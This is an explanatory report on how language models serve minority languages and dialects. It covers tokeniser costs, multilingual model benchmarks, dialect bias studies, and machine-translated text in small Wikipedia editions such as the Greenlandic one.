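Another weakness of the digitality score is that it relies on two language-identification programs, fastText and CLD3, whose standard versions each recognise fewer than 200 languages. If Khanna and Li used those versions, most languages would have scored zero for web pages no matter how many existed.

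A language's online presence can be out of proportion to its number of speakers. Khanna and Li contrast Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little online text, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers but a much larger online presence relative to its size. However, Javanese has its own edition of Wikipedia, so it would probably count as a stronghold in a study where most languages have almost nothing online. Khanna and Li attribute the pattern to colonial history. Their map shows under-represented languages concentrated in Africa, Asia and Oceania, but they did not test this explanation against others, such as differences in income or internet access.

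### How a tokeniser splits a word

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, demonstrate it on the string "she_shakes_shoes", where the underscore stands for a space:

| Step | Pieces | New token |
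|---|---|---|
| Start | s h e _ s h a k e s _ s h o e s | |
| 1 | sh e _ sh a k e s _ sh o e s | sh |
| 2 | sh e _sh a k e s _sh o e s | _sh |
| 3 | sh e _sh a k es _sh o es | es |

The pair *s h* occurs three times, so the tokeniser merges it first. After three merges, the 16-character string is down to 9 pieces. Real tokenisers continue until they have a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. Many start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can handle any character, but an unfamiliar one may take two to four tokens.

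To split a new word, the tokeniser starts from single characters and applies the same joins in the same order. The Irish word *ionchomharthú*, meaning "tokenisation", contains neither *sh* nor *es*, so the tiny tokeniser above would leave it as 13 letters. A tokeniser trained on a lot of English splits it into fewer pieces, because some letter sequences common in English also occur in the Irish word.

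Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, report that the tokeniser of an English version of BERT splits the Irish word *ionchomharthú* into *ion*, *cho*, *m*, *hart* and *hú*, although the parts that carry meaning are *ion*, *chomh*, *arth* and *ú*. The splits also separate the letters in *mh* and *th*, which Irish spelling treats as units. The same tokeniser splits the English *tokenization* neatly into *token* and *ization*. BERT uses WordPiece, a relative of BPE that chooses the joins which most increase the probability of the training text, but Platzgummer and colleagues note that newer tokenisers give similar results.

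BPE has no built-in preference for English. With enough Irish text, it would learn longer Irish pieces, though these might still not match the structure of words. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) tested nine tokenisers, some of them designed for Indian languages, against expert-reviewed divisions of Hindi and Marathi words. Even in the best case, only 35% of the cuts inside words fell between meaningful parts.

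A tokeniser can handle a language much more efficiently when even a modest share of its training text is in that language. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained tokenisers on 48 MB of French and English parliamentary proceedings, varying only the proportion of French. With no French, French sentences needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as their English versions. With 25% French, they needed 1.17 times as many, and adding more French brought little further benefit. This is encouraging for a bilingual tokeniser, perhaps one for Irish and English, but hundreds of languages can't each make up a quarter of a shared tokeniser's training text.

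### What the extra tokens cost

Developers who use a commercial model usually pay by the token. Researchers measure the disadvantage by counting the tokens in matching texts:

P = tokens in the other language / tokens in English

At the same price per token, a text costs P times as much to process as its English version. A model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, holds 1/P as much. If a document has 10,000 tokens in English and 40,000 in another language, P is 4. At the $2.50 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in May 2026, the English version costs 2.5 cents and the other version 10 cents. A window of 128,000 tokens fits 12 such documents in English, but only 3 in the other language. A reply with four times as many tokens also takes four times as long to appear if the model produces tokens at the same speed.

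In a long conversation, the cost difference can exceed a factor of four. Many services resend the whole conversation to the model at each turn, and Serval reports that Google charges twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once the input exceeds 200,000 tokens. If each turn adds 5,000 tokens in English, the higher price begins at turn 41. With P = 4, it begins at turn 11, and each turn from turn 11 through turn 40 costs eight times as much as in English.

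*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) extended an earlier comparison of prices for English and Japanese to 21 more languages. The same year, Petrov and colleagues found that a text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

Tokenisers have since improved for many languages, but very unevenly. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured 20 African languages, and Serval and Arimbur and colleagues covered other regions. The table shows the number of tokens relative to English for a few of these languages. It gives results for o200k, the tokeniser OpenAI used for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models, and the lowest and highest results in the same study.

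| Language | o200k | Lowest | Highest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1.61 | 1.54 (Mistral) | 1.89 (Qwen3) | Serval |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.08 (o200k) | 2.36 (DeepSeek) | Serval |
| Odia | 5.01 | 1.43 (Sarvam) | 12.93 (Mistral) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Santali | 13.72 | 1.81 (Sarvam) | 13.72 (o200k) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 2.47 (Gemma 4) | 9.68 (GPT-4) | Somide |
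| N'Ko | 8.92 | 5.96 (Qwen 3) | 8.92 (o200k) | Somide |

Odia is the main language of the Indian state of Odisha, Santali is an Indigenous language of eastern India, and N'Ko is a script for the Manding languages of West Africa. Sarvam, an Indian company, builds models for the country's languages.

Several of these researchers work for companies that build AI products, and two of the teams have developed their own tokenisers. But token counts are easy to check, and the results agree well where the studies overlap. Three of the studies report values between 1.57 and 1.61 for Hindi on o200k.

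Somide's figures are harder to interpret because they compare tokens per word, and languages differ in how much meaning a word carries. Churchill and Skiena compared whole sentences on the same OpenAI tokeniser and found that Amharic takes 5.9 times as many tokens as English, rather than 7.4. Somide estimates that an assistant answering a million queries a month would cost $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. With the sentence-based ratio, the Amharic figure would be about $1.1 million. Somide calculates that the Amharic assistant would cost $49,500 on Gemma 4, which has lower prices and a better tokeniser for Amharic. A developer can therefore avoid most of the expense if a cheaper model is good enough.

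Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, found that six tokenisers used an average of 2.28 tokens per word for Irish and 3.10 for Maltese, compared with 1.23 for English and 1.52 for French. Irish and Maltese are official languages of the European Union, but that status evidently hasn't made them efficient to process.

Writing in an unusual script is a major disadvantage, but languages that use the Latin alphabet can also need many more tokens than English. Mizo, a language of north-eastern India, uses the Latin alphabet and still needed between 1.8 and 2.1 times as many tokens as English on every tokeniser that Arimbur and colleagues tried. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports a small test of GPT-4o's tokeniser on explanations for beginner programmers, in which the ratio was 2.37 for Yoruba and 1.56 for Bengali, which uses a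 non-Latin script. Yoruba uses Latin letters with tone marks and dots underneath, which tokenisers may handle badly. The Yoruba text was a machine translation that no fluent reviewer had fully checked, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Older tokenisers also gave developers a reason to avoid some languages' own scripts. On GPT-4's tokeniser, Telugu in Latin letters needed a quarter as many tokens as the same text in Telugu script. The difference had mostly disappeared on o200k, and on Sarvam's newer tokeniser Telugu script needed fewer tokens than Latin letters. People who use a free or flat-rate chatbot don't pay for tokens directly, but developers may respond to the cost by offering shorter conversations or leaving a language out.

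Newer tokenisers have not helped every language. Santali needed slightly more tokens on o200k than on GPT-4's older tokeniser, while Hindi's token count fell from 4.78 times the English count to 1.57 times. A larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee fewer tokens. Gemma 4 has a far larger vocabulary than Qwen 3, but Qwen 3 needed a third fewer tokens for N'Ko.

A tokeniser is also difficult to repair once the model has been trained, because the model has no embeddings for the new tokens. Churchill and Skiena estimated embeddings for characters, drawn from 12 languages, that a small Llama model had previously split into several tokens. The model's final internal vectors often stayed similar, but this doesn't show that it would write equally well.

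### One model for many languages

The languages in a multilingual model share its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A language that makes up a millionth of the training text has little influence on those parameters, and adjustments for other languages can undo what the model learned from it. But sharing also helps small languages, because what the model learns from other languages can improve its performance on them (cross-lingual transfer). So it isn't obvious in advance whether a language would be served better by a model trained on it alone.

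Chang and colleagues tested this by training over 1,000 small models, called Goldfish, for 350 languages. Each model learned one language from at most the equivalent of 1 GB of English text and had at most 125 million parameters. They compared these with multilingual models of 4.5 to 10 billion parameters. For each test sentence, they gave a model the first half and measured how much probability it assigned to the real second half.

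The comparison also included an extremely simple bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. The table shows the number of languages in which each of these models did better than the large model.

| Large model | Languages compared | Goldfish better | Bigram model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 4.5B | 102 | 60 | 24 |
| XGLM 7.5B | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 46 | 32 | 20 |
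| MaLA-500 10B | 175 | 111 | 11 |

A program with a memory of only one token did better than BLOOM in 20 of 46 languages. These results suggest that covering many languages can make a model perform very poorly in some of them. The version of XGLM for only 30 languages did much better, but those languages also had a fair amount of text.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared capacity. Each Goldfish model also had a tokeniser made for its own language and was often trained on more or better text in that language, so any of these differences could explain its success. BLOOM could hardly have learned Akan from 12,000 words even if it had been trained on no other language.

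In a later test, models had to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one in 74 languages, where guessing would have scored 50%. Goldfish models were right 78.8% of the time on average. Newer multilingual models had nearly caught up, at least among those with about a billion parameters. Versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 that size scored 78.0% and 77.4%. Chang and colleagues didn't test any of the leading commercial models, which are far larger.

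Goldfish models were much weaker at tasks that required reasoning. They scored 28.2% on a reading comprehension test where guessing would score 25%, though the small multilingual models did no better. A model like this might be useful for predictive typing or grammar checking, but it couldn't answer questions about a government form.

A language model needs a fair amount of training text even to produce fluent sentences. Given the prompt "Goldfish are", an English model trained on 5 MB of text produced "a few years of the most of the most". One trained on 100 MB produced the grammatical but odd "a great way to get your fish in the wild". Chang and colleagues could find the equivalent of 100 MB for only 166 of their 350 languages.

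### How well do the models answer?

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions about mathematics, geography, economics, law and general facts. Professional translators had put the questions into 16 African languages. On average, the models scored 30 percentage points higher in English, but the gap varied a great deal:

| Model | English | Average of 16 African languages | Gap |
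|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 90.6% | 75.6% | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 62.2% | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.8% | 51.1% | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.2% | 39.0% | 40.2 |

Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between English and the African languages. This is partly because a model that already scores 90% in English has little room to improve, but scores in the African languages also rose. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 2 points higher than GPT-4o in English and 13 points higher in the African languages. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The scores are evidence that the gap was closing then, but they can't be used to estimate its size in late 2026.

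Averages across a continent also hide large differences between languages. Somide combined published scores for GPT-4o on three kinds of task and found that it averaged 74% in Swahili and 69% in Hausa, but 45% in Lingala and 37% in Wolof. Anyone who claims that the gap is closing therefore has to specify the language. A model designed for many languages may also perform poorly in a particular one. Aya 23, which its developers trained for 23 languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, scored below chance in Lundin and colleagues' test.

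Researchers disagree about whether poor tokenisation makes models' answers less accurate. Lundin and colleagues compared accuracy with tokens per word for ten models and five subjects. In all 50 comparisons, accuracy was lower in languages that needed more tokens, but only 12 results were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Somide found no correlation for GPT-4o across 15 languages. None of Lundin and colleagues' results for GPT-4o was significant after correction either, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

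The amount of training text probably matters more than tokenisation. GPT-4o averaged 59% in Amharic, which needed 7.4 tokens for every English one by Somide's measure, but only 37% in Wolof, which needed 1.5. But comparisons between existing languages can't rule out an effect of tokenisation, since languages with little text tend to have poor tokenisation too. A better experiment would train otherwise identical models on the same text with different tokenisers.

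The tests favour English because most are translations. Platzgummer and colleagues report that about 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, require knowledge of Western cultures, and that 84.9% of its geography questions concern North America or Europe. A model could score well in Irish partly because it had learned facts about the United States from English text. One alternative is IRLBench, which is based on the exams Irish students take at the end of secondary school. But good tests are expensive. Platzgummer and colleagues put the cost of developing and reviewing one for 29 languages at nearly $80,000.

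Multiple-choice scores probably also overestimate how well models write, a skill they need to help a Wolof speaker with a letter. In the experiments with Hindi, Tamil and Korean kin terms, models recognised the right word far more often than they produced it.

### A single point of failure?

Quesada's third charge was that dependence on a few models creates a single point of failure. The danger is that different products will make the same mistakes. If two translators each get a sentence wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

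P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two language products each give wrong answers 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 4% of the time, so a user who compares them will usually notice a mistake. If both use the same model in the same way, they will be wrong together 20% of the time, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look reliable. English speakers can often check a doubtful answer elsewhere, but speakers of a minority language may have no independent dictionary or website to consult.

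Tokenisers are direct evidence that products can inherit the same weakness. Churchill and Skiena report that Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 both have vocabularies based on the one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Telugu needed 8.44 times as many tokens as English with all three tokenisers. One of Sarvam's models, built on a Mistral model, had exactly the same token counts as Mistral's, including nearly 13 times as many tokens for Odia as for English.

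Such problems can spread through Alibaba's Qwen models, which are a popular base for adaptation. Qwen3's tokeniser uses 4.56 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, according to Serval, while Gemma 3's uses only 1.34 times as many. Anyone who adapts Qwen3 for Hindi without changing its tokeniser keeps the higher token count, however much Hindi text they add.

Products can also share a weakness because their developers make similar design choices. In *Translating the Translator*, Agrawal, Feng and Leung (2026) argue that popular tools for building AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps) are designed on the assumption that agents will communicate in English. They compared two setups using a small version of Aya 23. In both, one agent extracted facts from a passage and another used them to answer a question. The agents either worked in the user's language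 or switched to English, with a third agent translating the answer back.

Using English reduced the share of exactly correct answers by 13 percentage points in Spanish, 17 in Arabic, 28 in Chinese and 31 in Hindi. Exact matching is a harsh measure because a translated answer may be right but worded differently. With partial credit for matching words, the loss fell to 18 points in Chinese but only to 28 in Hindi. The experiment shows how one common design could put many speakers at a disadvantage. It tested a single model in four very widely spoken languages, so it doesn't show that different products make the same errors in a minority language.

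Shared models also bring these languages large benefits. OpenAI's change of tokeniser cut Bengali's token count from 5.9 times that of English to 1.7 times, which made Bengali cheaper to process in every product that adopted the newer models. o1-preview averaged 76% across 16 African languages, far beyond what a Goldfish model could do, although their scores come from different tests.

"Single point of failure" is therefore too strong a term for languages that have a real alternative. A developer who finds Santali too expensive on an OpenAI model can use one from Sarvam, whose tokeniser has a Santali-to-English token ratio less than a seventh of OpenAI's. The term is more accurate for N'Ko. Ten of the 11 tokenisers that Somide tested needed between 8.6 and 8.9 times as many tokens for N'Ko as for English, so a developer who switched from OpenAI to Google, Meta, Mistral or DeepSeek would have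 almost exactly the same problem.

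## Do the models favour standard varieties over dialects?

German has plenty of language technology, but most of it works much better for Standard German than for the dialects that millions of people speak at home. English shows a similar pattern. In tests of models released up to 2024, chatbots usually replied in the standard variety to people who wrote in a dialect, misunderstood them more often and gave them more demeaning replies. The preference predates the models, because schools and governments had already settled which varieties people would mostly write.

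### How languages acquired a standard

A standard variety is one that people accept across regions, regard as the best form of the language and record in grammars and dictionaries. Institutions also enforce it, as when a teacher marks a dialect word as a mistake. The sociolinguist Britta Schneider (2022), in *Multilingualism and AI*, traces modern standards to print, mass schooling and the nation state. Printing gave readers across a country the same spelling and grammar. Governments spent heavily on schools, grammars and dictionaries to spread them because they wanted nations with a single language, although no such nation has ever existed. People came to see the speech of those in power as neutral and other ways of speaking as departures from it.

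Standard language ideology is the belief that a language's standard variety is inherently better or more correct. Linguists reject it, because dialects have consistent rules of their own. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, give the example of African American English, which many Black Americans speak. Its grammar is complex and regular, but people who don't know the rules often dismiss it as "broken English".

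In a 2024 article that Platzgummer and colleagues summarise, Schneider argues that LLMs depend on this history. To predict text well, a model needs a huge amount of writing that expresses the same things in much the same way. Universal schooling and mass literacy produced that writing. Schneider lists "phonetic spelling, standardized print literacy, and linguistic nationalism" among the conditions that made LLMs possible.

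Uniform spelling helps a model learn words. Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text, split equally among five spellings. The model then has 200 examples of each spelling instead of 1,000 of one, and it also has to learn that all five are the same word. This would hardly matter in English, but in a dialect with little text, many spellings might occur only once.

Schneider's argument explains why a model would learn Standard German more easily than Bavarian, but it doesn't show that a model can learn only from standardised text. Developers can partly make up for a lack of uniform text. Aepli and Sennrich, cited by Platzgummer and colleagues, made models better at handling closely related varieties by randomly changing letters in standard-language training text.

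### How the preference enters a model

The training text is the most obvious source of the models' preference for standard varieties. Developers often use Wikipedia, and Schneider reports that academically educated men aged 18 to 30 write the largest share of it. Filters then remove some of the informal writing found elsewhere. According to Smith and colleagues, blocklists, which discard web pages containing certain words, disproportionately remove non-standard English. Hate speech detectors also wrongly flag Black users' tweets more often than other people's.

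A model can exaggerate whatever is most common in the text that remains. Schneider cites a 2019 comparison of English-to-Spanish translations, in which human translators rendered *picture* as *imagen* about 80% of the time and machine translation did so nearly 100% of the time. If a program always chooses the most probable word, a dialect word could disappear from its output when it competes with a more common standard one.

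Language codes determine which varieties developers can keep track of. Bavarian has a three-letter code, but South Tyrolean, which belongs to the Bavarian group, does not. Developers therefore can't easily find South Tyrolean text in the main catalogues or report how well a model handles it. Tags such as "fr-CA", for the French of Canada, distinguish countries but not regions within them. Even a variety with a code may have almost no text. Platzgummer and colleagues looked up German dialect groups in OPUS, a large collection of translated texts, and counted the words in the biggest resource for each:

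| Dialect group | Speakers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 15,000,000 | 156,237 |
| Alemannic | 7,162,000 | 3,030 |
| East Franconian | 4,900,000 | 0 |
| Upper Saxon | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Kölsch | 250,000 | 6,940 |

Kölsch, the dialect of Cologne, has more than twice as much text here as Alemannic, which has almost 29 times as many speakers.

Developers can also create a standard unintentionally through their instructions to translators. In 2022, Meta's No Language Left Behind project needed professional translations of the same 3,001 sentences to test its software in about 200 languages. The team first asked linguists whether each candidate language had a standardised written form, and left out many languages that had none or were mainly oral. Translators and reviewers then had to agree on the script, spelling, borrowed words and new terms for each language. All of a language's translators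 started with the same 200 sentences, and reviewers commented on these before the translators continued. Reviewers checked a fifth of the finished sentences, and the team accepted a language only if its translations scored at least 90% for quality.

These rules make a test more reliable, but they favour particular varieties. The team used the Maastricht variety for Limburgish, which people speak in the Netherlands and Belgium, and a literary variety for Sicilian. Software that translated into another variety of Limburgish would probably score worse on these sentences even if its translations were perfect. The team recognised that its guidelines could push a language towards one variety and leave some speakers feeling they had to follow an alien standard. It included several regional varieties of Arabic and used two scripts for languages such as Kashmiri. It also expected that related varieties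 could help each other in training, so adding another would take only a little more data.

Speech recognition has a similar problem, because developers usually judge it by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the reference transcript

Someone in South Tyrol might ask *Versteasch du mi?* ("Do you understand me?"), which in Standard German is *Verstehst du mich?* If the reference transcript is in Standard German, a program that writes down what the person said is scored as getting two of the three words wrong, an error rate of 67%. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, object that such scoring assumes only one transcript is correct when several may be legitimate. They also criticise transcription guidelines that impose standard spelling on local forms. But the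 right transcript depends on its purpose. Standard German makes better subtitles for viewers from elsewhere, while a linguist studying the dialect needs the speaker's exact words.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which may add to the preference for standard varieties. Kingsley Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that instructions to reward correctness and consistency lead raters to favour standard English, even if they don't speak it. He cites a 2022 study in which AI data labellers in six countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, felt constrained by quality rules that reflected Western norms. This makes his argument plausible, but what the workers felt doesn't show how much their ratings changed any model. Researchers could measure the effect by training two copies of a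 model, one on ratings collected with such instructions and one on ratings collected without them.

### What the experiments found

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues published the best-known study of dialect prejudice in *Nature* in 2024. They found that language models made what they called covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. The models were more likely to suggest that speakers of African American English should have less prestigious jobs, be convicted of crimes and be sentenced to death. These were answers in an experiment, but a model used to sort job applications could also treat applicants differently, even if the only information it had about their race was how they write.

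In another 2024 study, Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English: Standard American, Standard British and eight others. For each of the eight, the replies contained over 84% fewer of that variety's features than the messages did. For Jamaican, Scottish, Singaporean and African American English, the reduction was over 96%.

Answering in the standard variety isn't necessarily insulting. A stranger from elsewhere would rarely answer a Scottish person in Scottish English, and might cause offence by trying. The ratings from native speakers are better evidence of harm. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, they rated replies to the other eight varieties 16% worse for stereotyping, 22% worse for demeaning content, 12% worse for condescension and 10% worse for comprehension. These figures come from Smith and colleagues, four of whom worked on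 the original study. Ugwuanyi gives slightly different figures (19% for stereotyping, 25% for demeaning content and 9% for comprehension), but the pattern is the same. The percentages compare groups of replies, so they don't show how often a user would receive a demeaning one.

Dialect can also make a model worse at solving problems. Lin and colleagues (2024) gave several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, equivalent reasoning questions in African American English and standard English. Almost all the models did markedly worse on the African American English versions. Since the problems were the same, a lack of subject knowledge can't explain the difference.

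Models also have trouble imitating varieties. Ugwuanyi describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. ChatGPT exaggerated the variety's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different language. Another linguist found that ChatGPT often slipped into American English when he had asked for Standard British English. These are anecdotes, but the British example suggests that models may favour one standard over another, as well as favouring standards over dialects.

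Koenecke and colleagues (2020) compared commercial speech recognition systems and found a large gap. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Blaschke and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with dialects from south-east Germany. Even the best model they tried was clearly worse at turning dialect speech into written Standard German than at transcribing Standard German speech.

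None of these experiments tested a chatbot released after 2024, so they can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still have these prejudices. Newer models may well understand dialects better, as they do many languages with little text available. But a model that understands a dialect perfectly could still rate a job applicant lower for using it, so researchers would have to test comprehension and prejudice separately. For their 2026 paper, Platzgummer and colleagues asked several chatbots *Versteasch du mi?* ("Do you understand me?"), and the chatbots answered yes. This is mildly encouraging, but a chatbot could have guessed the meaning from the question's resemblance to Standard German.

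### Nigerian English and the word "delve"

Ugwuanyi's paper, published in July 2026, is an essay about varieties of English around the world and reports no new experiment on models. Its most original part is about how people judge writing they think a machine produced. In April 2024, the American investor Paul Graham posted that an email proposing a project to him contained the word *delve*, which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post had over 17 million views. Many people from Nigeria and elsewhere replied that they had learned such formal words at school. Some worried that teachers abroad, who already suspected foreign students of cheating, would now have another reason to.

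A *Guardian* columnist suggested instead that ChatGPT had picked up *delve* from African workers who helped train it, since the word was much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of online news and found that *delve into* was most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, and that Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This is a good reason not to treat the word as distinctively Nigerian, but it doesn't refute the columnist, because news articles are not business correspondence and the word could still be more common in Nigeria than in Britain or the United States.

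The dispute also suggests that models can harm people who do write in a standard variety. The people who complained had learned a formal, written English, and they came under suspicion because a model's English resembled theirs.

### South Tyrol and Kurdistan

Dialects can lack technology for very different reasons. Platzgummer and colleagues compare South Tyrolean, which Verena Platzgummer speaks, with the varieties of Kurdish, which her co-author Sina Ahmadi speaks.

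About 300,000 people in South Tyrol, Italy's northernmost province, speak local German dialects in everyday life. Italy annexed the area in 1919 and the Fascist government suppressed German, but since an autonomy agreement in 1972, German has gradually gained equal standing with Italian, and children can go to German-speaking schools. People speak Standard German mainly at school and with tourists, and many consider it somewhat foreign. They increasingly write in dialect on WhatsApp. The dialects lack language technology mainly because they have relatively few speakers and developers either count them as Bavarian or leave them out.

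In a fairly small project, Ducceschi and Franzini (2025) took Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and trained it further to turn South Tyrolean speech into written Standard German. The word error rate fell from 56% to 12%, and an archive now uses the model to transcribe and translate recordings. Speakers who can't use a tool in dialect can usually switch to Standard German, so Platzgummer and colleagues consider the danger to the dialects remote, though they don't rule it out.

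Kurdish has over 40 million speakers across several countries, so a lack of speakers can't explain its difficulties. Turkey banned its public use from 1923 to 1991, and Iran promoted Persian in its place. In some regions, parents began speaking the state's language to their children. Governments also left Kurds with little published text, and researchers and companies that collected data often did not share it. Northern and Central Kurdish have fared best. Both have a written standard of some kind, and Kurdish gained official status in Iraq's autonomous Kurdish region.

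Platzgummer and colleagues scored six varieties on how much they are used in education, the media, publishing and official business. The table compares these scores with the amount of recorded speech available for training and with support from the main translation services. Linguists disagree about whether Zazaki and Hawrami are Kurdish, but speakers of both identify as Kurds.

| Variety | Institutional uses (out of 4) | Recorded speech | Google and Microsoft translation |
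|---|---|---|---|
| Central Kurdish | 4 | 200 hours | yes |
| Northern Kurdish | 4 | 200 hours | yes |
| Southern Kurdish | 2 | 10 hours | no |
| Zazaki | 2 | 2 hours | no |
| Hawrami | 1 | 20 hours | no |
| Laki | 0 | 2 hours | no |

Developers might offer Southern Kurdish speakers a tool made for Central Kurdish, which uses the same script. Platzgummer and colleagues predict that some people would then switch to Central Kurdish online, while others would give up Kurdish there and use Persian or Arabic, since most Southern Kurdish speakers under 50 already know one of these two languages well. The prediction is reasonable, but they offer no measurements of what speakers do. Offering no tool at all could push people towards Persian or Arabic too.

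South Tyrolean could benefit considerably from its own label, a test set and some further training of existing models. These would also help Southern Kurdish, but that language needs people to produce and share far more text and speech too, which is harder without schools and public institutions that use it.

### Can a standard help a minority language?

The Kurdish table is also evidence in favour of standardisation. Northern and Central Kurdish, the two varieties with a standard, are the ones that schools, broadcasters and translation services use. A standard makes it easier to print one textbook for many villages, and advocates of standardisation have long argued that it helps people from different regions understand each other. But these two varieties also have the most speakers and the most political support, and either could explain their advantage, so we can't tell from the table whether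 standardisation caused it.

Other evidence for the benefit is mixed. Bromham and colleagues detected no effect from laws providing for minority-language education, and the new Kunwinjku spelling standard made some speakers afraid to write. A standard may help a language in school while discouraging some of the people who speak it best. Its effect probably depends largely on whether it draws on the varieties people use and whether teachers treat other varieties as mistakes.

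### Do speakers want machines to use their dialect?

Many speakers apparently want a machine to understand their dialect more than they want it to reply in that dialect. In 2024, Blaschke and colleagues surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects, who consistently prioritised tools that accept dialect over tools that produce it, and speech tools over text tools. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English to chatbots that used their own variety.

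Smith and colleagues give several reasons why imitation might be unwelcome. The native speakers in the 2024 ChatGPT study found ChatGPT's imitations of their varieties demeaning more often than its replies to standard English. Even a good imitation can mislead people, as when Russian accounts posed as Black Americans online to spread misinformation. Imitation can also hide where words came from. One popular "Gen Z Translator" built on ChatGPT often produces African American English but presents it as young people's slang.

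But a model that refuses to use a dialect disappoints people who want answers in it, and may confirm the impression that only the standard variety suits serious purposes. A sensible default would be to understand as many varieties as possible and use a non-standard one only when the user asks. This would leave open whether the model should also use that variety for outsiders, who can make the same request as native speakers.

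### Could chatbots weaken standards instead?

Schneider points out that technology companies, unlike governments that ran national schools, have no particular interest in teaching people to speak correctly. They want products that work and make money, and their models learn from whatever people write in large enough quantities. If most of the training text were informal, models might spread forms that schools reject. Platzgummer and colleagues consider this possible because more people consider a standard the best form of their language than use it, and standards in parts of Europe were already loosening before chatbots existed.

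The linguist Christian Mair, whom Ugwuanyi cites, expects AI to make English both more uniform and more varied. Models favour standard forms, but they also learn from social media posts and video transcripts in many kinds of English. Developers could also encourage variety, for example by adding small components that adapt a model to a dialect without retraining all of it. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) recommend choosing training text that accurately represents the varieties a model is meant to handle.

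The idea that models will weaken standard varieties has so far been argued but not measured. In the experiment with ten varieties of English, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received messages full of dialect and left most of it out of their replies, which suggests the opposite, at least for those two models.

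## Does machine-written text damage small languages online?

Machine translation lets people publish in languages they can't read. Critics fear a loop in which poor translations fill the web in a small language, developers train models on them, and people use those models to publish more poor text. The first step has clearly happened in several languages. There is some evidence that such text makes models worse. The evidence that it harms learners is only anecdotal, and there is no direct evidence that it harms any language as people speak it.

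### Why scarcity strengthens the loop

A given amount of machine-written text matters far more in a language that has little other text. If people have written H pages in a language and machines have written M, the machine-written share is:

share = M / (H + M)

Suppose the owner of a website uses machine translation to translate 2,000 English pages into two languages. People have written 1,000,000 pages in one language and 1,000 in the other. Machine translations now make up 0.2% of the pages in the large language and 67% of those in the small one. If 1% of human-written sentences and 30% of machine-translated sentences contain a serious error, and all the pages are the same length, then about 1% of all sentences in the large language contain a serious error, compared with about 20% in the small one.

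A developer then trains a new model on all this text, and somebody uses it to publish another 2,000 pages in the small language. What happens next depends on how well the new model writes:

| Error rate of the new pages | Error rate of all text in the small language |
|---|---|
| 40% | 28% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 16% |

Online text in a small language gets worse only if a new model makes more errors than the average page it could have learned from. This doesn't have to happen, because developers can filter out some of the bad pages and the model can apply what it learned from other languages. But even text with a 10% error rate is much worse than what the language's own speakers wrote.

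Wikipedia has an unusually large influence on this process. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers typically repeat high-quality sources, such as books and Wikipedia, several times in a model's training text. A bad Wikipedia article may therefore count several times. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) notes that a program developers use to sort web pages by language was trained on Wikipedia. If a language's Wikipedia edition is full of nonsense, the program could learn to accept similar nonsense from the rest of the web.

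### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Jacob Judah's report for *MIT Technology Review*, *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (September 2025), drew wide attention to the problem. It opens with Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic in Copenhagen and took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia about four years earlier. The edition had some 1,500 articles, including one that gave the population of Canada as 41, and Wehr started by deleting almost all of them. Hardly any of the contributors had spoken Greenlandic, and a growing number had pasted in machine-translated text.

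Eurac Research's *Greenland*, an article by the minority-rights researcher Mattia Zeba, explains that many pages looked plausible to people who don't know Greenlandic but were unreadable or wrong. Volunteers on a large Wikipedia edition would probably have noticed within days, but on the Greenlandic edition Wehr had to check everything himself.

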